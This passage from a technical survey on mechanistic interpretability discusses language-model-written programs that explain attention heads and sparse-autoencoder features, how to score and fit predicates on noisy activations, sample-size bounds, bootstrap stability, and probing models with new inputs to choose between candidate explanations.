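IoU = Σ min(A, Â) / Σ max(A, Â),

where A holds the real weights and Â the predicted ones. Since every row of both tables adds up to 1, this equals m / (2 − m), where m is the share of the weight that the program puts in the right place.

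For each head, Hayes and colleagues picked the program with the highest IoU from the whole library. The mean IoU of these best programs was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B. At these scores, a head has about 82%, 85% and 88% of its attention weight, respectively, where the program predicts. The programs did much better than random or uniform attention. They did worst on BERT, in which tokens can attend to both earlier and later tokens. The paper's appendix gives lower means, 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama, so the exact figures are uncertain.

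A simple program can score highly. If a head puts 90% of every token's weight on the first token, the five-line program above gets an IoU of 0.9 / 1.1, or 82%, which is higher than any model's mean. Such heads are common, and programs that attend mainly to the first token dominate GPT-2's early layers. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that many of the high-scoring programs are not very complex.

### When another head's program fits better

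The best program for a head was hardly ever the one that Claude had written for it. The appendix gives these figures for two of the models:

| Model | Heads | Mean IoU of the head's own program | Mean IoU of the best program | Heads for which another head's program was best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 144 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 95.8% |
| TinyLlama | 704 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 99.9% |

These percentages correspond to six heads in GPT-2 and one in TinyLlama that did best with their own program. Randomly assigning TinyLlama's 704 programs, one to each head, would also give one head its best program on average. So by this measure, seeing a head's own weights did not help Claude write the best program for it.

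The library's many near-duplicates may be part of the explanation, since small differences determine which of them scores highest. But they can't be the whole explanation, because TinyLlama's mean score rises from 0.28 to 0.67 when heads can use each other's programs. For a typical head, Claude was given the evidence but missed a better program that it wrote for another head. One draft and one revision are therefore a weak search. Testing every program on every head improves the results with little compute, but it doesn't show how much better a program outside the library might be. As with beam search, a low score doesn't prove that no simple rule exists.

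This also makes it harder to call any one program *the* explanation of a head. The name and comments of a borrowed program describe what Claude saw in a different head. The program's predictions are just as good as if Claude had written it for this head, but a larger library might well contain a better program with different logic. Several programs may also be instance-equivalent on the test sentences.

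*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that the output of automated systems can vary substantially from run to run, and that agreement with human explanations can hide problems. It proposes an evaluation based on whether components are functionally interchangeable. A similar test could be useful here. If one program fits two heads in the same model, exchanging their attention weights should make little difference to the model's output.

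### Putting the programs into the network

Hayes and colleagues tested the programs by replacing heads' attention weights with the programs' predictions while the model ran, starting with the heads that had the highest IoU. The network still computed what information to copy from each token, so the programs explain which tokens a head attends to but not what it copies from them.

They then measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity rose by as little as 16% on average. They compared this with two controls, applied to the same heads in the same order:

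- *Wrong category.* Each head gets a random program of a different type from its own, for example one based on grammar instead of the first token. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% within the first 5–10% of heads.
- *Deletion.* The head's contribution is zero. This did less damage than the wrong programs. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, it did more damage than the right programs at every level tested. In TinyLlama, deletion and the right programs were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads were gone.

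Hayes and colleagues conclude that the heads with the highest scores are largely attention sinks, which put most of their weight on one uninformative token and contribute very little. This probably also explains why a wrong program is worse than no head, since it makes a nearly idle head copy information from unrelated tokens. The wrong-category control is imperfect because programs in different categories sometimes predict similar patterns. Hayes and colleagues ran a check to rule this out, but it failed for all three models.

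The perplexity test used the same kind of stories as the programs' development, so the researchers also tried six sets of multiple-choice questions. Replacing 30–40% of heads did not significantly lower the scores, which they take as evidence that the programs capture almost everything these heads do. The deletion control weakens that conclusion, because deleting heads gave nearly the same scores as replacing them until about half were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. Up to that point, the scores can't be used to tell a good program from no head at all. Each test also had only 200 questions, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points for a score near 50%. The perplexity results for GPT-2 and Llama-3B are better evidence, because replacing heads with programs did better than deleting them from the start.

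### More attempts or more revisions

Hayes and colleagues suggest improving the method with several rounds of revision. Work on hidden programs gives some idea of how much this could help, because there the right answer is known to be a program. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) had language models use records of play to reconstruct 75 programs that play games such as poker. The programs were 29 to 443 lines long. Each model had five rounds to revise its reconstruction, which was scored by the distance between its moves and the hidden program's moves in new games.

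The best model, GPT-5, closed 72% of the distance between a simple starting program and the hidden one, and the weakest closed 34%. Each model came within 1% of a perfect match on at most seven of the 75 targets. So a language model usually finds only an approximation, even when a fairly short program is known to exist.

Revising worked better than guessing repeatedly. When GPT-5 wrote five independent candidates and a selection step picked among them, the average distance was 0.23. With five rounds of revision on the same kind of evidence, it was 0.16. For the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, the figures were 0.28 and 0.23. But depending on the model, 16–55% of targets ended with a program worse than an earlier version, so it is important to keep the best version rather than the latest.

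GPT-5.4-mini also did worse when it received a written summary of the games instead of the full records. Its average distance rose from 0.23 to 0.35, although summaries helped in one of the five games. A prompt that lists only a head's strongest weights is a summary too, and some of the missed programs may have depended on details it left out.

A language model can also run its own experiments before revising a program. Rahmani and colleagues let the models write game opponents meant to provoke informative moves. This improved the result in 16 of 20 combinations of model and game, but the average gain was very small for three of the four models. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports clearer gains from letting an agent experiment on its candidate programs between evaluations. On twelve problems that required recovering an equation, the system found the correct form more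 often than the same system without experiments.

A stronger language model helps too. Rahmani and colleagues cut GPT-5.5's remaining distance from 0.15 to 0.08 by giving it better tools and more time to reason. An older model wrote the library for attention heads, with one revision per program, so the library's scores probably understate what this method can now do.

### Programs that reproduce wrong answers

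In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to explain mistakes on puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids that illustrate a hidden rule, which the solver has to apply to a new grid. For each puzzle, they showed a language model a program that gives the correct answer and a wrong answer from a person or another language model. They asked it to change a few lines so that the program would give the wrong answer instead. They then ran each edited program and kept those that reproduced the wrong answer.

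In one puzzle, the rule is to colour the least common shape red and the others blue. A frequent wrong answer matches a program that colours the rightmost shape red. This simpler rule works on the first two examples but not on the third.

A program's output could differ from the answer in up to two cells if the grid had ten or more, to allow for slips such as clicking on the wrong cell. If any of the 15 candidates for an answer came closer than that, the others had to be just as close. Two cells are 20% of a ten-cell grid but only 2% of a hundred-cell grid, so the rule is proportionally stricter on larger grids. But even on a large grid, if only four cells differ from the background, a program could get half of them wrong and still pass. A fixed allowance of mismatched rows would have the same problem for a feature that rarely fires.

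With this tolerance, the method found programs for 49% of the human errors and for 51–63% of the language models' errors. LeGris and colleagues also tried every possible edit to a single line, about 16.7 million programs. This took 16 hours on 52 processor cores and explained 26% of the human errors, while the language model explained 52% on the same puzzles. The language model did better because it could change several lines at once, which would create too many combinations to enumerate. The language model also found 89% of the matches that the exhaustive search found.

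Most errors had more than one explanation, with a median of two different programs per error. To test how often the method found the right one, LeGris and colleagues created 148 errors by editing correct programs. When the language model could change up to three lines, it found a program that reproduced the output for all but one of these errors, but it recovered the exact planted program only about two-thirds of the time. When it found a different program that reproduced the output, a classifier assigned the error to the planted type in only 57% of cases.

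One of their controls would also be useful for features. The editing procedure can shorten programs but not lengthen them, so LeGris and colleagues also ran it on correct answers. The resulting programs were 5% shorter than the correct ones, while the programs for human errors on the original training puzzles were on average 19% shorter. Only the difference of about 14 percentage points is evidence that people oversimplify. Similarly, a language model that tends to write short programs will make features look simple, and running it on output sets from known, complicated conditions would measure this tendency.

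### What changes for a feature

A program for a feature can be much simpler than a program for an attention head, because it only has to return yes or no for one token. If tokens are whole words, the predicate "a number after a month name" could look like this:

```
def fires(tokens, i):
    return i > 0 and tokens[i].isdigit() and tokens[i - 1] in MONTHS
```

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a system in which a language model writes programs like this for sparse-autoencoder features. New systems for explaining these features, such as *SAEExplainer* (2026), *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) and *From Input to Output* (2026), produce sentences. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), an agent runs Python code to test its hypotheses about a feature, but it still describes the feature in words. The semantic regexes of Boggust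 and colleagues are closer to code because they use a structured language.

Friedman and colleagues did not use a language model to write their rules, which can be run on sparse-autoencoder features. For each feature, they took 10,000 pairs of earlier features from the network's weights and ranked them by importance. The rules fitted less well in later layers. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) also starts from the weights. It rewrites a small trained network as a program in RASP, a language for the operations such networks perform, and then looks for a small part that is sufficient on its own. Both methods tie the program to the network's computation, whereas a program from a language model only has to agree with the recorded outputs.

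The results on attention heads may not carry over to features. Trivial programs do well on attention because every row of weights adds up to 1, and much of that weight often goes to the first token. A feature is usually zero, and the trivial program "never fires" has an IoU of 0. Sharing programs may also help less. Many heads do nearly the same thing, but an autoencoder's features are supposed to respond to different things, so a program for dates will be no use for misspellings. Programs could still share smaller pieces of code, such as the list of months. The prompt would also have to include near misses as well as tokens on which the feature fires.

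A replacement test would also need a different design. Replacing a single feature with the program "never fires" has the same effect as deleting the feature, so a test over ordinary text would show almost no difference between a good program and a useless one. The test has to concentrate on tokens where the feature or the program fires. The program also has to supply an activation value, such as the feature's average activation when it fires.

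Replacing all of an autoencoder's features at once is far harder. The research group EleutherAI describes an attempt to do this with natural-language descriptions in *generating text using nl to simulate activations*. A language model read each description and judged whether the feature was active on a given token. It recognised fewer than half of the active features and about 90% of the inactive ones. But only about 50 of the 131,000 features are active at a time, so a 10% error rate produces about 13,000 false alarms per token. EleutherAI estimates that a usable replacement must recognise 99.9–99.99% of inactive features. Even 99.9% would leave about 130 false alarms per token. The predicted activation strengths were also poor, with correlations of at most 0.21 with the real ones.

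The same arithmetic would apply to programs, but they take little enough computation to run for every feature on every token, whereas EleutherAI showed its language model only the active features and 1,000 inactive ones. An equation could replace the yes-or-no condition to predict activation strengths. *SymTorch* (2026) records the inputs and outputs of part of a network, fits a separate equation to each output number, and can run the equations in place of that part. But the equations take the part's numerical inputs, so a reader would still have to find out what those inputs mean.

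The number of rows needed to check programs from a language model depends on how many programs the model wrote, not on the infinitely many that Python allows, as long as the model never saw those rows. For 4,000 candidates, the sample bound used earlier for enumerated formulas gives about 230 rows for an error of at most 5%, and 113,000 rows for an error of at most 0.01%. Both are less than half of what 15 billion enumerated formulas require. At nine cents each, programs for 131,000 features would cost about $12,000.

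## Fitting and scoring predicates when activations are noisy

Real features seldom match a short predicate exactly. Suppose the table in the running example gains a ninth row:

| Row | Text | A | B | C | Fires? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | The shop opens on June **2**. | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |

The feature fires on rows 1 to 3 but not on row 9, which has the same atom values. Any predicate built from A, B and C has the same value on all four rows, so none fits every row. The best ones are true on all four and wrong only on row 9. "A and B" (a number after a month name), "A and not C" (a number outside code) and "A and B and not C" all do this, so they tie at a precision of 0.75, a recall of 1 and an IoU of 0.75.

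Adding an atom can restore a perfect fit. "A and B, and the token is not 2" is true on rows 1 to 3 and false on the rest, but the extra atom only rules out row 9. An atom added with "or" can likewise serve only to fit a single row. According to *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2022), overfitted logic programs often have extra clauses that cover individual noisy examples. A good method has to tolerate a few errors without accepting bad predicates.

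### Why a row might not fit

In research on learning programs from examples, noise usually means that something corrupted the recorded outputs. A feature's activation is the result of a calculation, and running the model again on row 9 would give the same number, apart from rounding. So the misfit has a cause, and there are several candidates:

| Cause | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary cut-off | The activation is 1.9 and the cut-off is 2 | Look at the activation |
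| Wrong label | In "She asked June 2 questions", a word list marks "June" as a month | Read the text |
| Missing atom | The feature fires only on odd numbers after a month | Look for a property that the exceptions share |
| Graded feature | Activations on dates range from 0.5 to 5 without a gap | Plot the activations of the rows that the predicate picks |
| Polysemantic feature | The feature also fires on unrelated text, which the predicate misses | Sort the missed rows into groups |

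The odd numbers are less silly than they look, because 31, 1969 and 7 are all odd.

More data helps with random mistakes, which tend to average out. It doesn't help with a badly placed cut-off or a missing atom, because these cause the same errors whenever the same kind of text appears. Handa and Rinard (2020), in *Inductive Program Synthesis over Noisy Data*, describe a problem of this type called approximate program synthesis. The data are clean, but no program in the language reproduces them, so the aim is to find the simplest program among those with the lowest error. Most of the theory of noisy data assumes random mistakes, so its guarantees don't automatically apply to features.

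### Counting errors and charging for length

The simplest remedy is to choose the predicate with the fewest errors. On the nine-row table this barely narrows the choice, because all eight Boolean functions that fit the first eight rows now tie at one error. The result also depends on which errors matter more. If avoiding false positives comes first, the best predicate is "never fires", because any predicate over A, B and C that selects a firing row also selects row 9, which is a false positive.

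Another option is to fix a tolerance. In the version that Handa and Rinard call "at most k wrong", the simplest program with no more than k errors wins. With the atoms A, B and C, the answer changes with every step in k:

| Errors allowed | Simplest predicate |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 1 | "A and B" or "A and not C" |
| 2 | "B" |
| 3 | "never fires" |

A tolerance makes sense when someone knows roughly how many labels are wrong, for example from checking a sample by hand. Otherwise, the choice of k largely determines what the feature appears to detect.

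Researchers more often add a charge for length and minimise

errors + λ × length,

where λ is the number of errors that an extra atom must remove to be worth including. With λ = 1, the nine-row table gives these totals:

| Predicate | Atoms | Errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| never fires | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| A and B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| A and B, and the token is not 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Each extra atom removes exactly one error, so all four predicates tie. The longest predicate wins if λ is smaller and "never fires" wins if it is larger, so no value of λ makes "A and B" the sole winner. If there were ten rows like each of rows 1 to 8, and still only one exception, "A and B" would beat the other three for any λ between 1 and 10, though "A and not C" would still tie with it.

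Even with the charge, a predicate can score best because one of its atoms matches by accident. If the vocabulary includes "odd number", then "an odd number after a month name" fits all nine rows with two atoms and no errors. Its total of 2 is lower than that of every predicate in the table.

### How the charge for length works in practice

This is the trade-off of minimum description length (MDL), which TALOS also uses to help rank its decision trees. *Learning MDL Logic Programs from Noisy Data* (Hocquette, Niskanen and colleagues, 2024) uses it with λ = 1. The paper's system, MAXSYNTH, learns logic programs from positive and negative examples. It finds small programs that each cover at least one positive example, then uses a constraint solver to find the lowest-scoring combination. The head of a rule ("x fires if …") counts as part of its length, so on the nine-row table "A and B" would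 score 4 and "never fires" only 3, which means that three firing rows are too few to justify any rule.

The empty program has a penalty of exactly one unit per positive example, so the search can skip any program whose penalty must be at least that high. Suppose a feature fires on 50 rows and some candidate wrongly selects 45 others. Every more general candidate also selects those 45, so the search can skip any of them with a length of five or more, because the penalty would be at least 50. On one game-playing task, rules like this cut the number of programs tested from 21,025 to 136.

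Hocquette and colleagues added noise by flipping the labels of randomly chosen training examples. On four tasks based on the puzzle game Zendo, with 20% of labels flipped, MAXSYNTH classified 94–100% of new examples correctly, compared with 58–74% for POPPER, which rejects any program with a false positive. On another game, with 30% of labels flipped, MAXSYNTH's accuracy was still above 90%, while POPPER and a third system were below 55%.

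However, penalizing length can reduce accuracy when the data are clean. On one task without any flipped labels, POPPER found a program of length 11 that was right on every test example. MAXSYNTH returned a program of length 5 that misclassified two training examples, for a combined score of 7 (length plus errors), in effect treating two genuine examples as mistakes. Its accuracy on the test examples was 75%. This is a risk for features because their exceptions are seldom random.

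The effect of λ also depends on the size of the table. A penalty of one error per atom is heavy with nine rows, but it hardly restrains the search with 10,000 firing rows, where an atom only has to remove two errors to improve the score. Hocquette and colleagues note that their method also works with separate weights for length, false positives and missed examples.

*An Empirical Comparison of Cost Functions in Inductive Logic Programming* (Hocquette and Cropper, 2026) compares seven cost functions on more than 1,000 tasks from 25 domains. The search always finds the best program for the chosen cost function, so differences in the results come from the cost function rather than the search. No cost function was best in every domain, but minimising errors, with program length only as a tie-breaker, came first or joint first in 15 domains, and minimum description length (MDL) did so in 10.

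MDL did badly with fewer than ten positive examples and best with more than 100. In a data set about a university department, one candidate rule had length 5 and covered five positive and two negative examples. The rule removed five errors but added seven units, five for its length and two for its false positives, so MDL returned the empty program. Cost functions that minimize false positives first also sometimes returned the empty program on noisy data, as with row 9. A researcher using MDL on a feature should therefore collect at least a few hundred firing rows, which is usually easy with a large corpus.

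Hocquette and Cropper also found that shorter programs don't always generalise better. Using length to break ties made a statistically significant difference on synthetic data but not on real-world data. They suggest that this is because people often build synthetic tasks around simple rules. Features are learned in training, so they probably resemble the real-world data more. This weakens the case for using short predicates to reduce error, though they are still easier to read.

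### A charge in bits

Counting one unit per atom and one per error is crude, because some atoms are much more specific than others. *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues, 2025) instead scores a rule by the length in bits of a message that states the rule and then uses it to describe the examples. A choice with probability P takes −log₂ P bits to send, and the best rule gives the shortest total message.

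Their worked example uses the numbers 0 to 9. The numbers 2 and 5 are positive examples, 3 is a negative one, and the candidate rule is "prime". The message has these parts:

| Part of the message | Bits |
|---|---|
| The atom "prime", which appears in 4 of the 16 background facts | 2.0 |
| Two numbers for how reliable the rule is | 6.5 |
| How many of the examples are prime | 3.6 |
| Which three of the four primes are the examples | 2.0 |
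| The labels: 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.12 is about 0.093 | 3.4 |
| Total | 17.5 |

The fourth part penalizes broad rules. Suppose "A" is true of a million tokens in a corpus and "A and B" of only 10,000. Singling out three firing tokens takes about 20 more bits under "A" than under "A and B", because there are 100 times as many tokens to choose from each time. This would favour "A and B" even if the table had no non-firing rows. Sharma and colleagues report that their method can learn from positive examples alone, and that it does better than MAXSYNTH's objective function when examples are few or unbalanced.

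The calculation assumes that every token covered by the rule was equally likely to become an example, which isn't true when the examples are the strongest activations. If the feature fires most strongly on dates in legal documents, its top examples would make the rule "a date in a legal document" look better than it is.

### Matching the penalty to the noise

The best way to penalise errors depends on how they arise. Handa and Rinard showed this with programs that transform strings, such as phone numbers. In one experiment, they took 16 problems with four to seven examples each and deleted one character from every output. A penalty designed for single deletions recovered a correct program for all 16 problems, and a general measure of edit distance did so for 8. A penalty that only counts wrong outputs needed one to four undamaged examples on every problem.

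This worked because a phone number with a missing digit still contains most of the right answer. A wrong yes-or-no label contains nothing useful, so the method has no direct equivalent for output sets. But the activation behind the label contains more information, and a penalty could reflect its distance from the cut-off. If the cut-off is 2 and a predicate returns true, an activation of 1.9 is a much smaller error than an activation of 0. No one seems to have tried this for executable predicates.

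Knowing the error rates also helps to set the penalties. In the Bayesian version of the problem, the most probable program is the one that minimises

−ln P(program) − Σ ln P(observed output | program's output).

If longer programs have a lower prior probability, the first term penalizes length. To illustrate the second term with hypothetical numbers, suppose that 10% of the tokens that meet a feature's true condition fall below the cut-off, and that 0.01% of other tokens rise above it. Each non-firing row that the predicate picks then adds about 2.3 to the total, and each firing row that it misses adds about 9.1. A missed firing row counts about four times as much as a false positive because the feature almost never fires by accident, so a row where it fires probably meets the true condition.

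In *Program Synthesis Over Noisy Data with Guarantees* (2021), Handa and Rinard derive the optimal penalty given some knowledge of the noise source, and give conditions under which more data makes the search more likely to find the right program. *Inductive Program Synthesis over Noisy Datasets using Abstraction Refinement Based Optimization* (2021) presents a faster algorithm with the same guarantees. Both papers assume that a hidden program generated the outputs before noise affected them, but a feature may not have such a program.

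These methods also don't remove the ambiguity between predicates. Handa and Rinard's algorithm groups programs that give the same outputs on all the examples, then keeps the simplest program in each group. It would put "A and B" and "A and not C" in the same group because they give the same outputs on the nine rows.

Handa and Rinard suggest cleaning data by deleting or correcting the examples a fitted program gets wrong, but this would often be a mistake for features. If "Canadian city" describes a feature well except that the feature never fires on Montreal, the Montreal rows are the evidence for an absence rule. Another of their variants is more useful here because it lets the user name examples that the program must get right, such as rows someone has checked by hand.

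### Which scores fall when a predicate is wrong

When no candidate is perfect, the choice of score determines which one is chosen. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores by starting with a correct description of a neuron and damaging it in two ways. In the missing-labels test, they removed a random half of the rows the description applied to, making it too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they added random rows until it applied to twice as many, making it too broad. A good score should fall in both tests. A score passed if it fell by at least 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of neurons. It had to meet this threshold both for real neurons and for simulated ones that matched a concept perfectly.

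Only five scores passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, F1 (the F-measure), IoU, and the area under the precision–recall curve. An example with made-up numbers shows why the others have trouble. Take a million tokens, a feature that fires on 1,000 of them, and a predicate that starts out perfect:

| Score | Perfect predicate | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels |
|---|---|---|---|
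| Accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| Recall | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Area under the ROC curve (AUC) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Accuracy hardly changes because both the feature and the predicate are off on nearly all tokens. AUC, which measures how well a predicate ranks firing tokens above the others, is similarly insensitive to false positives, since 1,000 of them are few among 999,000 non-firing tokens. Oikarinen and colleagues found that rare activation explains most of the failures. Every score except recall passed the extra-labels test for simulated neurons active on more than 10% of inputs, but sparse-autoencoder features are active far less often.

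Random extra rows are an artificial kind of error, but replacing concepts with real broader categories gave nearly the same results. Passing both tests is only a minimum requirement. IoU passes, but it can't distinguish the three conjunctions in the nine-row table.

### Why mixing top and random examples fails

Correlation passes both tests on a random sample of inputs, but not when half the sample is the feature's strongest examples. OpenAI and Bricken et al. both used such mixtures. Oikarinen et al. copied the design with 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 random ones. In the extra-labels test, correlation fell for only 60% of real neurons with this sample, compared with over 99% with a uniform sample.

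In the million-token example, the predicate that is twice as broad as it should be has 1,000 false positives, or one token in 1,000. A sample of 25 random tokens has about a 2.5% chance of including at least one of them. Otherwise, the predicate gets the same score as the perfect one. The top examples can't reveal the problem either, because the feature fires on all of them. Oikarinen and colleagues believe this explains why an earlier study found low F1 scores for some of OpenAI's descriptions that had very high correlations.

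It is better to run the predicate on the whole table, since this takes little computation. Weighting each random token by the number of tokens it represents would also correct the bias, but each of the 25 would stand for 40,000 tokens, so a single false positive would change the score drastically.

### Scoring without a cut-off

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested whether each score was higher for correct descriptions than for wrong ones, using neurons whose correct description is known, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier. Correlation did best, with an average of 0.88 out of 1, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87. IoU and F1 both reached 0.81, and recall 0.67. They think correlation does better because it uses the activations themselves, so it doesn't need a cut-off that suits every neuron.

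The same advantage applies to predicates. Suppose the cut-off is 2 and the activations are 4, 5 and 3 on rows 1 to 3 and 0 on rows 4 to 8. "A and B" has an IoU of 0.75 for any activation below the cut-off on row 9. Its correlation with the activations is 0.77 if the activation on row 9 is 0, and 0.91 if it is 1.9. The higher correlation suggests that the mismatch on row 9 comes from the cut-off, and the lower one suggests that row 9 is a real exception.

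A few very strong activations can dominate a correlation, and a yes-or-no predicate can't reach a correlation of 1 if the activations vary among the rows it picks. Reporting correlation alongside IoU, precision and recall takes almost no extra work. Precision and recall also distinguish wrongly included rows from missed ones, which suggest different causes. A predicate that captures only one meaning of a polysemantic feature has low recall, while one that ignores a necessary part of the context has low precision.

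### How far a score can be off

A score calculated from a sample differs from the score on all text of the same kind, and a search makes this worse because it selects the candidate that scores best on the sample. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculate how large the difference can be. They apply standard results about learning by treating neuron explanation as machine learning in reverse, where one searches for a human label that matches part of a network instead of a network that matches human labels.

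For IoU, let n be the number of rows on which the feature or the predicate (or both) is on. With |C| candidates, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every candidate's measured IoU is within

r = √( ln(2|C| / δ) / 2n )

of its true value. The |C| appears because the method divides the allowed risk δ equally among the candidates. At 95% confidence, the formula gives:

| Candidates | Margin with 1,000 rows in the union | Rows needed for a margin of 0.01 |
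|---|---|---|
| 1, chosen in advance | 0.04 | 18,000 |
| 1,198 concepts | 0.07 | 54,000 |
| 15 billion formulas | 0.12 | 136,000 |

Chance can raise the measured IoU of the search's winner and lower that of the truly best candidate, so the winner's true IoU can fall short of the best by up to twice the margin of error. For 15 billion formulas and 1,000 rows, this shortfall can reach 0.23. The best formulas for image neurons had average IoUs of only 0.04 to 0.08, so differences between them mean little without far more rows.

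Only rows in the union count, and for a rare feature these are a small part of the table. If a feature fires on 0.1% of tokens, getting 1,000 firing rows takes about a million tokens. Neighbouring tokens are also not independent, so the real margins are wider than the formula gives. However, Yan and colleagues point out that their bound ignores relations between concepts. Many of the 15 billion formulas are near-duplicates, so the margin formula may overstate the risk from searching them.

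Noise also increases the amount of data needed. For perfect fits, about 530 rows were enough to keep the error of any fitting formula below 5%. When errors are allowed, their rate has to be estimated, and the corresponding bound requires about 5,400 rows to do this to within five percentage points for the same 15 billion formulas. Halving that margin takes four times as many rows, compared with twice as many to halve the error for a perfect fit.

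In simulations by Yan and colleagues, accuracy stabilized faster than any other score they tried, but that is a poor reason to use it because accuracy fails both sanity checks. For a concept present in one input in 1,000, precision and IoU were much more stable than recall and AUC.

### Repeating the search on resampled data

The margins apply to the score, but the researcher may care more about whether the search would select the same predicate again. Yan and colleagues test this with the bootstrap. They draw rows at random from the probing set, with replacement, until they have a new set of the same size, then run the whole search on it and record the predicate it selects. After 100 rounds, they put the most frequently selected predicate in a "prediction set" and keep adding the next most frequent until the set accounts for at least 95 rounds.

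They applied this to Network Dissection's single-concept labels, and the results varied a lot between networks. The most frequent concept won 91% of rounds on average in a vision transformer, 79% in ResNet-50, and only 28% in ConvNeXt. Covering 90% of rounds took about two concepts in ResNet-50 and about seven in ConvNeXt.

For another labelling method, 100 rounds added only about 30% to the running time, because all the rounds share the same recorded activations. But repeating the slow, optimal search for formulas 100 times, at 5,768 seconds each, would take nearly a week per neuron.

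Yan and colleagues also give a guarantee that the prediction set contains the right concept, though its formula differs between the main text and the appendix. The guarantee assumes that a single search finds the right concept with high probability. If 95 of 100 searches returned concepts in the set, a right concept outside it could have been returned at most five times, which would be very unlikely.

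This argument requires the right concept to be among the candidates and to have a higher true score than every other candidate by a fixed margin. With 1,198 concepts and 1,000 rows in the union, the bound guarantees a 95% success rate for one search only if that margin is at least 0.15. Formulas will often fail this condition. For example, "A and B" and "A and not C" have the same score on all nine rows, and so on every resample, which means that how often each one wins depends only on how the search breaks ties. Merging instance-equivalent predicates before counting the winners would help.

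A more basic problem is that all 100 searches use resamples of one probing set, while the argument treats them as separate trials on fresh data. Resampling can show how much the result depends on particular rows. For example, about 35% of resamples of the nine-row table leave out row 9, and "A and B" fits all of those perfectly. But no resample can contain "She bought 12 eggs" if the original table doesn't. If the probing set is unrepresentative, every resample is likely to be unrepresentative in much the same way. Agreement between rounds therefore measures stability on this probing set and doesn't establish the stated probability of having found the right concept. For text, it would be better to resample whole documents, since tokens from the same document tend to resemble each other.

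Yan and colleagues open with a chest X-ray model in which a neuron seems to detect cloudy lungs but really responds to markings that one hospital puts on its images. If "hospital marking" isn't among the candidates, or if the marked images are always the ones with cloudy lungs, the search could return "cloudy lungs" in all 100 rounds.

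## Running the model on new inputs to decide between candidates

A researcher who suspects that the X-ray neuron responds to hospital markings can paste such a marking onto an image of clear lungs and run the model on it. New inputs can also separate atoms that always occur together in a corpus. For example, running the model on a few lines of JavaScript separates "is in code" from "comes from a .py file".

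### Two tests for three predicates

Three conjunctions fit the first eight rows of the running example: "is a number and follows a month name", "is a number and is not in code", and "is a number, follows a month name, and is not in code". They disagree only about numbers in prose with no month name before them, as in "She bought **12** eggs", and numbers in code that follow a month name, as in "# fixed on March **31**".

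Running the model on both texts gives one of four results:

| Fires on "12"? | Fires on "31" in code? | Conjunction that still fits |
|---|---|---|
| no | yes | A and B |
| yes | no | A and not C |
| no | no | A and B and not C |
| yes | yes | none |

The last result shows that the feature's condition isn't a conjunction of these atoms. If the language allows "or", each pair of test results leaves two of the eight Boolean functions possible, and a third test, on "sales" in `title = "March sales"`, distinguishes them.

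A single text of each kind may give the wrong answer. If 10% of the tokens that meet a feature's condition fall below the cut-off, one test has a 10% chance of giving a wrong "no". Taking the majority of three independent tests reduces that to about 3%. Each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of candidate formulas, so picking one out of 15 billion takes at least 34 tests.

### Extracting a query from a sealed program

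UNMASQUE solves the database version of this task, which *Shedding Light on Opaque Application Queries* (Khurana and Haritsa, 2021) calls hidden query extraction. The query is inside a program that an analyst can run on any database but can't read, for example because the source code is lost or encrypted.

One of their examples lists the ten unshipped orders with the highest revenue, using tables of customers, orders and ordered items. UNMASQUE recovers the conditions as follows:

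1. *Find the tables.* It renames one table at a time. If the program then stops with an error, the query uses that table.
2. *Shrink the database.* It splits the largest table in half and runs the program with only one half. If the program still returns something, UNMASQUE keeps that half, and otherwise it keeps the other. It continues until each table has one row. Even a table of 600 million rows takes only about 30 halvings.
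3. *Find the joins.* It changes the sign of a customer number in one table. If the output disappears, the query requires that number to match the one in another table.
4. *Find the limits.* It sets a column to its lowest possible value and then to its highest. If the output survives both changes, the query has no limit on that column. If not, UNMASQUE bisects the range to find the limit, such as an order date of 14 March 1995 or earlier.
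5. *Find the text patterns.* It changes one character at a time. In the example, every change to "BUILDING" empties the output, so the query requires that exact word.

UNMASQUE then builds tiny artificial databases to work out the grouping, the sorting and the maximum number of rows. Finally, it compares the recovered query with the program on large random databases.

Khurana and Haritsa's method depends on strong assumptions about the query: it uses each table at most once, contains no nested queries, and joins all its conditions with "and". Each filter must compare a single column with a constant. Under these assumptions, one row per table is always enough to produce an output. Those rows meet every condition, so if changing one value empties the output, the query must have a condition on that value's column.

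UNMASQUE recovered all 12 queries in a test on a 100-gigabyte database, usually after running the program a few hundred times. For the slowest query, shrinking the database took 98% of the time. In two open-source applications, 36 of 50 functions met the assumptions, and UNMASQUE recovered a correct query for each of them. By contrast, REGAL, which uses only one database and one output, found the right tables and joins for a simplified version of the orders query but got the filters wrong.

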